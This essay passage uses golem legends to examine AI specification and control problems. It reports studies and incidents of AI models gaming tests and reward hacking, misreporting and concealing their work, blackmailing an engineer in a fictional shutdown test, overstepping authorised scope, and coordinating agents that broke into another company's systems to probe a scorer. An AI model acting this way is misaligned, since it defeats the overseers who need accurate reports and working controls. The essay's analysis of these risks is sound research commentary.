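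*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments on how headlines affect people's beliefs about AI, with 9,300 participants in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom. One group read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

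The table shows how the ratings of people who read about extinction differed from those of the control group. The last column gives p-values, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, so a smaller p-value is stronger evidence of an effect.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p-value |
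|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February 2024 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | June 2024 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February 2024 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | June 2024 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May 2024 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
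| | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurred | May 2024 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June 2024 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. If the headlines had also distracted people from immediate harms, the seven other ratings should have fallen. Six went up, though mostly by amounts that could easily be chance. The seventh fell by 0.42 points in May, which just missed the usual threshold for significance. That fall is the best evidence in the paper for the critics' view, but it didn't recur when Hoes and Gilardi repeated the measurement a month later with a larger American sample.

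In mid-2024, people in every group also thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The experiments are large and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so their results deserve more weight than interviewees' opinions. But the results address only part of the complaint. The Royal Society was worried about regulators' time as well as the public's fears, and ratings don't measure how regulators spend their time. A respondent can rate both kinds of harm highly, but a minister who spends the morning on extinction can't spend it on biased software.

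The experiments also used headlines, which people read once and which had no characters or plot, so we can't infer from them the effect of a lifetime of robot films or of one good telling of a golem story. The most relevant finding for golem stories is the modest one that hearing about one danger needn't make people forget another.

### The researchers and the lawmakers

*A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* ("The social impact of science fiction's images of AI and robots"; Pintér, 2026) reviews English-language research published up to 2025. It concludes that people use science fiction as a frame of reference for AI, but that its effects on the public are complicated and depend heavily on context. Pintér is one of the two researchers behind the Budapest interviews, so the conclusions of the review and the interviews aren't fully independent. But the American panel study and the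 experiments fit the review's conclusion better than the idea that frightening stories simply make people afraid.

Pintér also describes a double standard among scientists, many of whom think that science fiction frightens the public but inspires researchers. Jenny Kitzinger, who interviewed scientists and policymakers and studied media coverage, argued in 2010 that the first half of this belief serves as an alibi, because scientists who can blame films for people's worries about a technology don't have to answer those worries. This is the genetic fallacy again, and experts who blame popular culture for the public's views of AI should consider whether they are committing it.

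Stories may matter more when they reach the few people who build AI. Appel and colleagues mention case studies of aviation pioneers who took inspiration from tales of space travel, and of virtual-reality researchers who took questions from cyberpunk novels. But they say the evidence for such influence is mostly anecdotal. Pintér notes that Elon Musk and Jeff Bezos are both science fiction fans and thinks this has affected their investments. It may have, but their being fans isn't enough to show that it did.

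Sarah Dillon and Jennifer Schaffer-Goddard ran a more systematic project on what AI researchers read. In *Scary Robots*, Cave, Coughlan and Dihal recommended asking members of the public similar questions to find out where their hopes and fears come from. Reading habits are a good place to start, but by themselves they can't show that the reading influenced anyone. An engineer who loves golem stories may build the same system as a colleague who has never heard one. To find an effect, a researcher would have to show that the engineer would have made a specific decision, such as how to design a shutdown procedure, differently without the stories.

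The European Parliament mentioned Prague's golem in its 2017 resolution on robotics. The drafters probably knew the story, or at least expected readers to know it, but the mention doesn't show that the story affected any provision. Evidence of that would be something like a draft that changed after someone raised the golem, or a speech that defended a particular rule by appealing to it. A rule about off switches wouldn't be enough, since engineers put them on ordinary machinery for reasons unrelated to the legend.

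Some scholars expect fiction to have much larger effects on the law. Paul Burgess argued in 2022 that fear of AI, shaped partly by science fiction, could change how people understand the rule of law. Pintér points out that this conjecture has no empirical support so far.

### An experiment with a golem in it

None of these studies tests a golem story, but it wouldn't be very hard to design one that did. Researchers could choose a single risk, for example that an AI system will keep following an instruction after its user would want it to stop. They would assign participants at random to three groups and give each group a text of the same length. One text would explain the risk with Rosenberg's golem, which keeps fetching water until the house floods. Another would use a technical case, such as a purchasing program that keeps ordering supplies because nobody gave it a limit. The third would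 explain the risk without a story or example. Giving the control group this third text is fairer than giving it nothing to read, because reading about AI at all might change people's answers.

The researchers would then ask about a new case, to find out whether participants had understood the risk or only remembered the story. They might describe a program that deletes old files to free up space and ask what could go wrong, and whether a more obedient program would be safer. They should also check for mistaken ideas participants might have taken from the golem story, by asking whether an AI system needs a body to do damage and whether a company that shuts down its own computers will stop copies of the system running elsewhere.

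Policy questions should be specific enough to reveal differences between the groups. Many people in every group would answer yes to "Should governments regulate AI?" It would be better to ask how participants would divide a fixed budget among testing instructions before release, building shutdown procedures and preventing unauthorized copies. Unlike a set of ratings, a fixed budget forces people to choose.

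Defenders of the golem story would presumably expect its readers to understand the new case at least as well as readers of the technical one, and to remember the lesson longer. Critics would expect them to make more mistakes about whether an AI has a body or can be copied. Both could be right, and a writer could then keep the story and correct those mistakes in the next paragraph. The researchers should therefore report the two sets of answers separately rather than combine them into one score for "understanding AI".

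The number of participants depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is:

people needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

Here *d* is the difference between the groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. The rule gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of that size. If one short text shifts answers by 0.2 standard deviations, each group needs about 400 people, or 1,200 in all. The researchers would need to recruit more people to repeat the questions two weeks later, as Appel and colleagues did, because some would drop out.

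With a larger budget, the study could add a group that reads about the Prague rampage. The flood and the rampage might well have different effects, since only the flood story shows what is wrong with the order. The researchers could also tell half the golem readers that the story is an ancient legend and the other half that a rabbi published it in 1909. If the first half found the risk more convincing, that would be evidence that the golem's supposed age makes the story more persuasive. They should ask whether participants already knew the legend, but only at the end, because asking earlier would bring up golems with people who weren't supposed to read about them.

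## What does the story get right about specification and control?

That experiment would test whether people learn the lesson of the flooded house from a golem story, but not whether the lesson is true of AI systems. Defenders of the story have a good case that it is. A machine can do great harm by pursuing exactly the goal its makers gave it, if the goal is slightly wrong and nobody steps in. The argument for this is more than sixty years old and doesn't depend on magic or the events of the legend.

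### The machine that outruns its owner

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960), a founder of cybernetics, disputed what he saw as a common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers didn't put in, and that the makers can therefore always interfere. His counterexample was a checkers program that used the record of past games to adjust how much weight it gave to factors such as captured pieces. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

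Such a machine may also finish a task long before anyone understands its method. Wiener compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react. In theory people can criticize what a machine does, but their criticism may come too late to help.

A slow owner may be able to stop the machine but not know that it is time to do so. Wiener illustrated this with locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves work but he can't stand up because he no longer gets signals about his body's position. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity has a similar problem. He could shut the factory down any day, but he may be bankrupt, with an enormous stock of bottles he can't sell, before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier.

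Wiener concluded that if we can't interfere effectively with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This ties the specification problem to the control problem. Rosenberg's golem floods the house only because its order has no stopping point and nobody is in the kitchen to stop it. Someone standing there could have limited the damage to a wet floor, and an order with a stopping point would have made supervision unnecessary.

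The conclusion depends on people being unable to interfere, and often they can. Someone who asks a chatbot to draft a letter can read it before sending it. The argument applies much better to an agent that sends a thousand letters overnight. Wiener's own extreme case was a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because humanity would probably not survive enough real nuclear war to train it. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed the country.

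### Literal-minded magic

Four years later, Wiener's *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) explained the same danger through old and new tales of magic. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", a couple wish for £200. They then learn that their son has died in an accident at his factory and that the company is offering them £200 in sympathy. Wiener thought magic was dangerous because it grants what people ask for, which may not be what they intended. He expected automation to be equally literal, especially when the machine could learn.

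The golem has little to do with this part of the argument, despite the book's title. Rabbi Loew appears in a passage on sorcery, as a man who claimed to have brought clay to life and who impressed Emperor Rudolf. For examples of wishes or orders carried out literally with disastrous results, Wiener used the monkey's paw and Goethe's apprentice. These were sensible choices, because the older golem stories have little to do with badly worded orders.

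The book also explains why people usually avoid such disasters. As we go along, we compare what we are getting with what we wanted, and turn back if the two differ. In Wiener's words, "the feedback goes through us". He said he would hate to be a passenger on the first trial of a car that steered itself by photoelectric devices, unless there was a handle he could use when it headed for a tree. If nobody can inspect a machine's work until it has finished, its designers have to foresee every step.

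Engineers of the time hoped to manage some of these dangers with *failsafe* devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly, as when a pump breaks down by emptying itself instead of exploding. Wiener thought such devices were useful but insufficient, because engineers can design them only for dangers they have already recognized. The letter on the golem's forehead has the same limitation. A rabbi can erase it when he sees the golem smashing up the street, but an owner who thinks everything is going well has no reason to.

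Wiener preferred to keep people involved in the work, and he used machine translation as an example. One could test a translation by having one machine turn an English text into Danish and a second, independent machine turn it back, then checking that the meaning had survived. Wiener called this test necessary but perhaps not sufficient. Two machines that returned every text unchanged would pass it, for example, even though neither had translated anything. He thought the best hope was an expert human translator who would correct the machine and teach it, as a schoolteacher teaches pupils.

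### A golem nobody can stop

In 2012, Muehlhauser and Helm took Wiener's worry to its limit with a thought experiment called the Golem Genie. An unstoppably powerful genie appears and says it will return in fifty years. You must then give it a consistent set of moral principles, which nobody can later amend and which it will enforce throughout the universe until the end of time. If you have none ready, it will adopt the first coherent moral theory it hears.

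Muehlhauser and Helm expect a disaster because the genie is both superpowerful and literal. Its superpower lets it reach its goals by very efficient methods that people wouldn't think of, and its literalness means it recognizes only precise rules and ignores common sense. A literal servant with only the strength of Rosenberg's golem floods one house, while a very powerful servant that respected what people meant could be a great help.

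If you tell the genie to maximize pleasure, it fills the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating one blissful experience forever. Muehlhauser and Helm then apply the same reasoning to a very powerful machine. If its goal is to minimize human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone, since dead people don't suffer. If its goal is to satisfy people's desires, it might alter their brains so they only want to lie quietly on the ground. Fixed rules can also fail. If a machine's only rule is never to harm humans, it has no permissible choice when every option, including doing nothing, would harm someone.

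As these examples illustrate, philosophers have found serious objections to every moral theory anyone has proposed. Muehlhauser and Helm take this as a sign that nobody has yet written down principles we would want a machine to enforce everywhere.

The Golem Genie improves on the Prague golem in one respect, because no one can stop it by erasing a letter. Readers therefore can't reassure themselves that the rabbi will regain control. But this is only because the thought experiment rules out any way of stopping the genie.

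A commentary published by IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, makes this easier to see. It praises the thought experiment as clever but warns that such stories can encourage sloppy reasoning, and it restates the argument in steps:

1. If something is vastly more powerful than we are and has goals that contradict ours, disaster for us is likely.
2. Any superintelligent AI we create is likely to be vastly more powerful than we are.
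3. Its goals are likely to contradict ours.
4. So if there is superintelligent AI, disaster for us is likely.

The genie story makes the first step vivid, but hardly anyone disputes that step. The story assumes the second step. According to IEET's commentary, some people think we could confine a superintelligent AI so that it had no means of changing the world to suit its goals. The story gives some support to the third step, because readers who try to write down principles for the genie will probably fail. But developers may not have to write any down. They could instead train a system on many individual cases, and the danger would then depend on what the system learns from them.

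When Muehlhauser asked an online forum for comments before publication, in *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, ‘The Singularity and Machine Ethics’*, some readers doubted that the genie helped at all. One said it "seems forced" and thought it would be unnecessary for people who understood the idea of a very powerful optimizer and unhelpful to everyone else. A second pointed out that the genie appears in a tiny part of the chapter and isn't mentioned again. A third said that the draft didn't explain the genie, and that readers shouldn't be left to imagine an evil one.

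The published chapter still introduces powerful optimizers first and drops the genie soon afterward, so the second objection still applies. The first objection may be too pessimistic, since people often understand a general idea only after seeing an example of it. But the approving commentator at IEET already knew the subject well, so that approval is weak evidence that a newcomer would learn anything.

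The third reader's worry about evil genies is a good reason to keep the golem in the name, because golems don't usually hate anyone. In the *Arabian Nights* tale that Wiener retold, the jinni has sworn to kill whoever frees him, and someone with that jinni in mind might think AI is dangerous only if it hates us.

### Why a better search can give a worse result

A powerful servant is riskier than a weak one partly because it has more ways to carry out an order. Muehlhauser and Helm quote the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who warned in 1984 that the wider the range of methods we leave to our servants, the more we expose ourselves to accidents.

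Suppose a company uses an AI agent to handle customer complaints and scores it by how many it closes each day. The company actually wants its customers' problems solved. The true value in the table is the number the company would give each action if it knew everything that happened, with zero for doing nothing.

| Action | Complaints closed (proxy score) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Send everyone a standard apology | 20 | 10 |
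| Answer the simple questions | 35 | 25 |
| Investigate the complaints and fix the problems | 50 | 50 |
| Refund everyone without asking why | 80 | −10 |
| Mark every complaint as resolved, unread | 100 | −60 |

A weak agent finds only the first three actions. It picks the highest-scoring one, which is to investigate the complaints, and the company gains 50. A stronger agent also finds the fourth action and refunds everyone, at a loss of 10. The strongest agent finds all five and closes every complaint unread, which scores highest but is worth the least. The company gave all three agents the same instruction, and each followed it by choosing the highest-scoring action it could find.

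Testing only the weak agent would also mislead the company. Among the first three actions, the score and the true value rise together, so a manager would reasonably conclude that the number of closed complaints was a good measure. It stops being one only when an agent can find the other two actions.

A little probability shows how this depends on the amount of search. Suppose that one in every hundred possible actions is harmful but scores higher than any honest action, and that an agent examines *n* actions chosen at random. Then:

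chance of finding at least one harmful high scorer = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

An agent that examines 10 actions has about a 10 per cent chance of finding a harmful one. With 100 actions the chance is about 63 per cent, and with 500 it is over 99 per cent. Since the agent always picks the highest-scoring action, these are also the chances that it will do something harmful.

Real systems don't search at random, and greater ability also helps them find good solutions. If the highest-scoring action were also the most valuable, more search would do no damage. The company could bring score and value closer together by phoning a sample of customers and counting only those who were satisfied. Closing complaints unread would then score badly. A strong enough agent might still find a way to please the customers who get a call and neglect the rest, but the bad actions would be harder to find.

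Like the golem with its bucket, the agent that closes complaints unread means no harm and disobeys nobody. But the story doesn't suggest that a more capable servant might do worse because it can find more ways to carry out the order. Rosenberg's golem has only one way of fetching water. A stronger one would flood the house faster but in the same way, so anyone who had watched it for a few minutes would know what to expect. The golem of Chelm does become more dangerous over time, but only by getting bigger. Someone who learned about AI from these stories might well expect the clumsiest systems to be the most dangerous and assume that more capable ones won't have the problem.

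### What happens in tests

Researchers call it *specification gaming* when a system scores well on its proxy objective in a way that defeats the purpose, or *reward hacking* when the objective is a training reward. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested for it in eight settings, five of them unrelated to programming. In one, a model played a salesperson who could reach the quarter's quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, an email assistant could advise its user to ignore a message that recommended replacing it.

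Every leading model tested gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the settings. Grok 4, from xAI, did so most often, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, did so least. Developers have since released several newer generations of models, so the ranking matters less than the fact that every company's models had the problem.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Developers had used it to improve the models' reasoning. In every pair, the later model gamed its tasks more often, with relative increases of 32 to 170 per cent. The average increase was 301 per cent in the programming settings and 43 per cent in the others, perhaps because much of the training had involved programming problems.

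Cheating increased partly because some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. They were like the weak complaints agent, which behaves well because it hasn't found the alternatives. A weak model's low rate of cheating is therefore little reason to trust a stronger model.

Letting the same model think for longer tests more directly whether extra search makes things worse, and the results are mixed. All six models gamed their tasks more at high effort than at low effort, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model also had at least one setting in which more thinking reduced the gaming, and the two Claude models gamed their tasks at least as much with no reasoning at all. Extra search can therefore make things worse, as in the invented example, and judging by the results of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues it often does, but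 not always.

In June 2026, specification gaming disrupted the measurement of OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, was trying to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model exploited bugs or used forbidden strategies more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how METR handled this.

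| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted it as failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Judged by score alone, GPT-5.6 Sol would be credited with tasks that take a person nearly seven working weeks. That figure would fall to about a day and a half of work if the evaluation also considered how the model got its score. METR didn't consider either figure robust.

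A few long tasks can have a large effect on the estimate, so the spread doesn't mean that the model cheated on most tasks. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post before publication. METR reports that this didn't change its conclusions, but cautions readers against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

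A model that cheats on tests might still behave well in ordinary use. OpenAI checked this by replaying real programming tasks from its own staff, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In about one task in 400, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results or uploading sensitive data to an unapproved service. OpenAI calls this rate low, and for a single user it may be. But a company that gave the model 4,000 such tasks a day could expect about ten incidents daily.

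### Misunderstanding an order and disregarding it

Rosenberg's golem floods the house because it doesn't understand what the water is for. If Loew's wife had told it to stop when the barrel was full, it would presumably have stopped. Current AI models, by contrast, can usually work out what a person wants from a vague request, so a chatbot asked about filling a barrel doesn't need to be told to avoid flooding the kitchen.

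A model can understand what users want and still pursue the score. In a 2025 report on reward hacking, mostly about OpenAI's model o3, METR found that when asked, models could state that their cheating wasn't what users wanted. "Understand" here means only that a model can state the user's intention correctly. It doesn't imply that the model is conscious or feels guilty.

In one test reported by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had to summarize several articles, one of which was missing. The model noted in its written reasoning that the article was missing, then made up a summary anyway. This answers the possible objection that a model might recognize cheating only afterward, as it would in a record of somebody else's work, without having taken it into account at the time.

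The same researchers also told models explicitly not to exploit particular features of a task. This reduced the gaming substantially but didn't end it, as a clear prohibition should have if the models had simply misunderstood. Misunderstanding therefore probably explains some of the cases, while in others the models went on doing what they had been told not to do.

The behavior of GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to classify. According to Transformer, OpenAI says the model is too eager to finish and tends toward "interpreting user instructions too permissively". In effect, it treats whatever the user hasn't forbidden as allowed. If a builder knocked down a wall because the client never said to keep it, the client would have trouble telling whether the builder had misjudged what the client would accept or hadn't cared.

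METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes hid its misbehavior, and that OpenAI had recorded the model trying to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence. This is hard to explain as a failure to understand what people wanted, because the model would have no reason to hide something it thought nobody minded.

This difference affects how we should read Wiener and the Golem Genie. Wiener expected a game-playing machine to ignore every consideration except victory according to the rules. Such a machine might not know about the other considerations, or it might know about them and disregard them. Muehlhauser and Helm describe their genie as recognizing only precise rules, which now looks like a poor description of language models. But they also say that common sense won't govern how a powerful machine pursues its goals, and that could be true even of a machine with plenty of common sense.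 Their argument still holds for a machine that knows about other considerations and disregards them, though the golem is a less suitable illustration of that case.

OpenAI ran into the problem again with GPT-6.1 Astra, a next-generation model that it had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in late September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). In some tests, it also failed to report accurately what it had done.

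Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model had become better at completing complex tasks. It was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a job is finished, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission and used outside services when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its limits with letting it push through obstacles. It would be unusual for a golem to get better at its chores while getting worse at respecting the rabbi's limits. The model is closer to the clever Greek slave that Wiener described in 1960, who ends up dominating his less intelligent Roman master. Wiener argued that owners want a slave to be both intelligent and completely subservient, but can't fully have both.

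The Astra case is only moderately strong evidence because it comes from OpenAI's own account, and the press reports give no figures for how often the model overstepped. It also slightly supports the optimists, because testers found the problem and OpenAI held the model back. But testing before release isn't always soon enough, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an evaluation.

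The inaccurate reports may be the most serious part, because they deprive people of the information they need to step in. Anyone in the golem's house could see the water on the floor, but a user who gets inaccurate reports can have a working stop button and no reason to press it. Wiener's patient with ataxia is in the same position.

Clearer instructions help with misunderstanding, but they won't do much about a system that already knows what people want. With such a system, developers have to change what training rewards, restrict what the system can reach, and check its work without relying on what it reports. OpenAI plans to keep the same underlying model, investigate the cause, and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behavior, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

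This may well work, but the new reward is also a proxy objective. Training can reward only what the evaluators judge to be correct, and if they can't distinguish an honest report from a convincing false one, it may reinforce both. METR has a similar concern. It was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, because OpenAI had detected and reported the cheating and so would probably detect worse tendencies too. If a future model showed far less cheating, METR might be more worried, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR says that determining whether such a model really cheated less or just hid it better would require deep access to the company's internal systems, which outside testers don't get in an ordinary pre-release evaluation.

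## What does the frame hide about how AI is made and behaves?

It is hard to tell whether a model has stopped cheating, partly because nobody explicitly programmed its behavior. Golem stories contain no similar problem. They also contain little about machines that talk, or about thousands of them running at once. But every story leaves things out, and it would be unfair to fault golem stories for omitting modern technology.

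A fairer test is whether a writer could add the missing feature and still have a golem story. If so, the usual versions merely omit the feature, and anyone who uses the golem to explain AI can add it. If adding it would turn the tale into something else, the story hides the feature systematically, and even a careful teller can't use the golem to explain it.

The test depends on what a golem story requires, which is little more than a clay figure brought to life by letters or a divine name. The figure needn't do housework or run amok, since Rava's man does neither. The golem frame is narrower because it always has one maker and one servant who grows dangerous. The frame can therefore leave out things that a golem story could include.

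### Nobody writes the inscription

The medieval mystics knew which letters to recite and could undo their work by reciting them backward. The developers of a language model write a training program, but the model's behavior isn't written in it. The model's weights start as more or less random numbers, and training adjusts them.

The first stage, *pretraining*, uses an enormous amount of text. The model assigns a probability to every word that might come next (strictly, to every *token*, which is a word or part of one), and the program compares this with the word that actually does. Suppose the text reads "The rabbi rubbed out the first", the next word is "letter", and the model gave "letter" a probability of 2 per cent. A common formula for the penalty is:

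penalty = −ln(probability given to the correct word)

Here the penalty is about 3.9. If the model had given "letter" a probability of 50 per cent, the penalty would have been about 0.7. The program works out whether raising or lowering each number in the model slightly would reduce the penalty, and moves the number a little in that direction. Then it goes on to more text. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) each had 6.9 billion such numbers and were trained on about 550 billion tokens, which is small by current standards.

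A pretrained model can continue almost any text, but it may respond to a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on sample conversations, and then often use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Nobody has to specify how to get a high score, so the model can learn to score well in ways the developers didn't intend, which is called specification gaming.

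Developers can look at every number in the finished model, but they can't read off what it will do the way a rabbi can read *emet*, so they mostly have to test it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic did this after its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. In one scenario, the model learns from company emails that an engineer is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair.

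Anthropic hadn't meant to train a model that would resort to blackmail, and its researchers considered three explanations. Their training for good behavior might have accidentally rewarded the wrong thing, or training for other abilities might have caused the fault. The training for good behavior might also have had a gap, so that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining. After a series of experiments, the researchers settled mainly on this third explanation. Nearly all of the training for good behavior had consisted of ordinary chats, whereas the test gave the model tools and left it to act alone.

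Repairing the fault also took trial and error. The researchers trained a model on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and didn't give in. This reduced bad behavior in three tests from 22 per cent to only 15 per cent. When the transcripts also explained the assistant's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with more of them to about 1 per cent. A set of conversations one twenty-eighth the size did as well, even though the user had the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. The researchers had to find this out by experiment because they couldn't read the model's goals in its weights.

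Claude's closest equivalent to a golem's inscription is Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on texts about the constitution and warned that a model might learn to recite it without acting on it. Models that remembered it better also tended to behave better in the blackmail test, which suggests they had learned more than how to recite it. But models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked "what do you think", and this was still true of Claude Opus 4.5. These are a company's findings about its own product, and other developers may get different results, though Anthropic had no obvious reason to want the difference in answers.

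Tracing misbehavior to its source can also take a long time. In Kohn's novel, the rabbi knows why his golem is shaking the synagogue because he remembers which paper he forgot to take out. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning reinforced the behavior. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

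Defenders of the golem comparison can reply that the golem's makers don't fully understand it either. The golem of Chelm grows every day though nobody ordered it to, which is a fair picture of abilities that go beyond what their maker intended. Scholem pointed out in 1965 that the new golem could learn, and a clay golem that learned would still be a golem. So the story can include a maker who is surprised by what his creation can do.

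Golem stories are less suited to describing a maker who doesn't know what his creation tends to do. The word on the forehead only brings the golem to life. Its goals come from its orders, so a household that knows the order usually knows the goal. A trained model can also have tendencies that neither its developer nor its user asked for. The Prague golem's rampage is a close parallel, but the teller can always explain it by the paper the rabbi forgot to remove. Anyone in Chelm could also see how tall the golem had grown, but a model's tendency to blackmail may not appear until somebody happens to test for it.

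Training is better counted as something the golem story hides, because adding it would remove elements close to the center of the tradition. A writer could have a rabbi shuffle billions of letters, keep every change that made the clay behave slightly better, and end up with an inscription he couldn't read. A generous reader might accept this as a golem story because letters still bring the clay to life. But it would no longer have the learned man who knows the formula and can therefore undo his work.

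### If the golem could argue

The usual golem can't talk, so its household never has to wonder whether to believe it. AI models do talk, and there is now good evidence that they can be very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a preprint first released in June, compared several AI models with human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

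In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. The table compares the change in their ratings with the change among people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

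| Persuader | Shift toward the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters had good reason to try hard. They helped choose the proposals, were paid to research them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, they practiced against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

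The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods, as the share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no connection with whether people felt their partner had lied.

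In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. On average, those who talked to an AI gave 21 pence more than people who had chatted about something else, and those who talked to a professional canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders or any effect on donations. The participants were also paid volunteers typing to a stranger, so a canvasser or friend talking in person might be more persuasive than the humans in the study.

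This matters for the control problem because somebody has to decide to use an off switch, and an AI system may be able to talk to that person. The experiments didn't test whether an AI could talk an engineer out of a shutdown. An engineer has more at stake than a survey participant and may know far more about the subject. But the fading would be little comfort, since the AI would only have to convince the engineer for a few hours.

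The golem tradition can accommodate all this. In the medieval tale of Jeremiah and Ben Sira, the creature already persuades the people who can unmake it to do so. A writer who wanted to warn about persuasive AI could keep the scene and change what the creature asks for.

Most versions therefore omit speech. The omission still does harm, because a reader who knows only the mute giant will expect the danger to be physical. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the model could harm people only through email.

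### Twelve hundred agents

The golem frame also has only one creature, which makes it a poor guide to what happened at OpenAI in July 2026, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account of how the agents came to do this.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software, and had started tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat, and found traces of other agents in a system they all used to install software. One agent set up a message board there. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them later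 took part in the attack.

When the agents broke into another company's systems, they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked, according to METR. They had already found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check they were trying to get around.

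They also divided up the work. One agent coordinated much of it and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. Others passed its assignments on, and some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk because the results would help the group. The coordinator had taken over from the agent that started the board, and that agent gave it a file of research notes. Those notes would have survived even if OpenAI had stopped the agent that wrote them, whereas a golem's experience is lost when it turns back into clay.

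Rare behavior also matters more when there are many agents. Suppose one agent in a thousand would try to contact others when stuck. A household with one servant would probably never find out. A company that starts 20,000 agents should expect about twenty to try, and if one succeeds in setting up a message board, the rest only have to find it.

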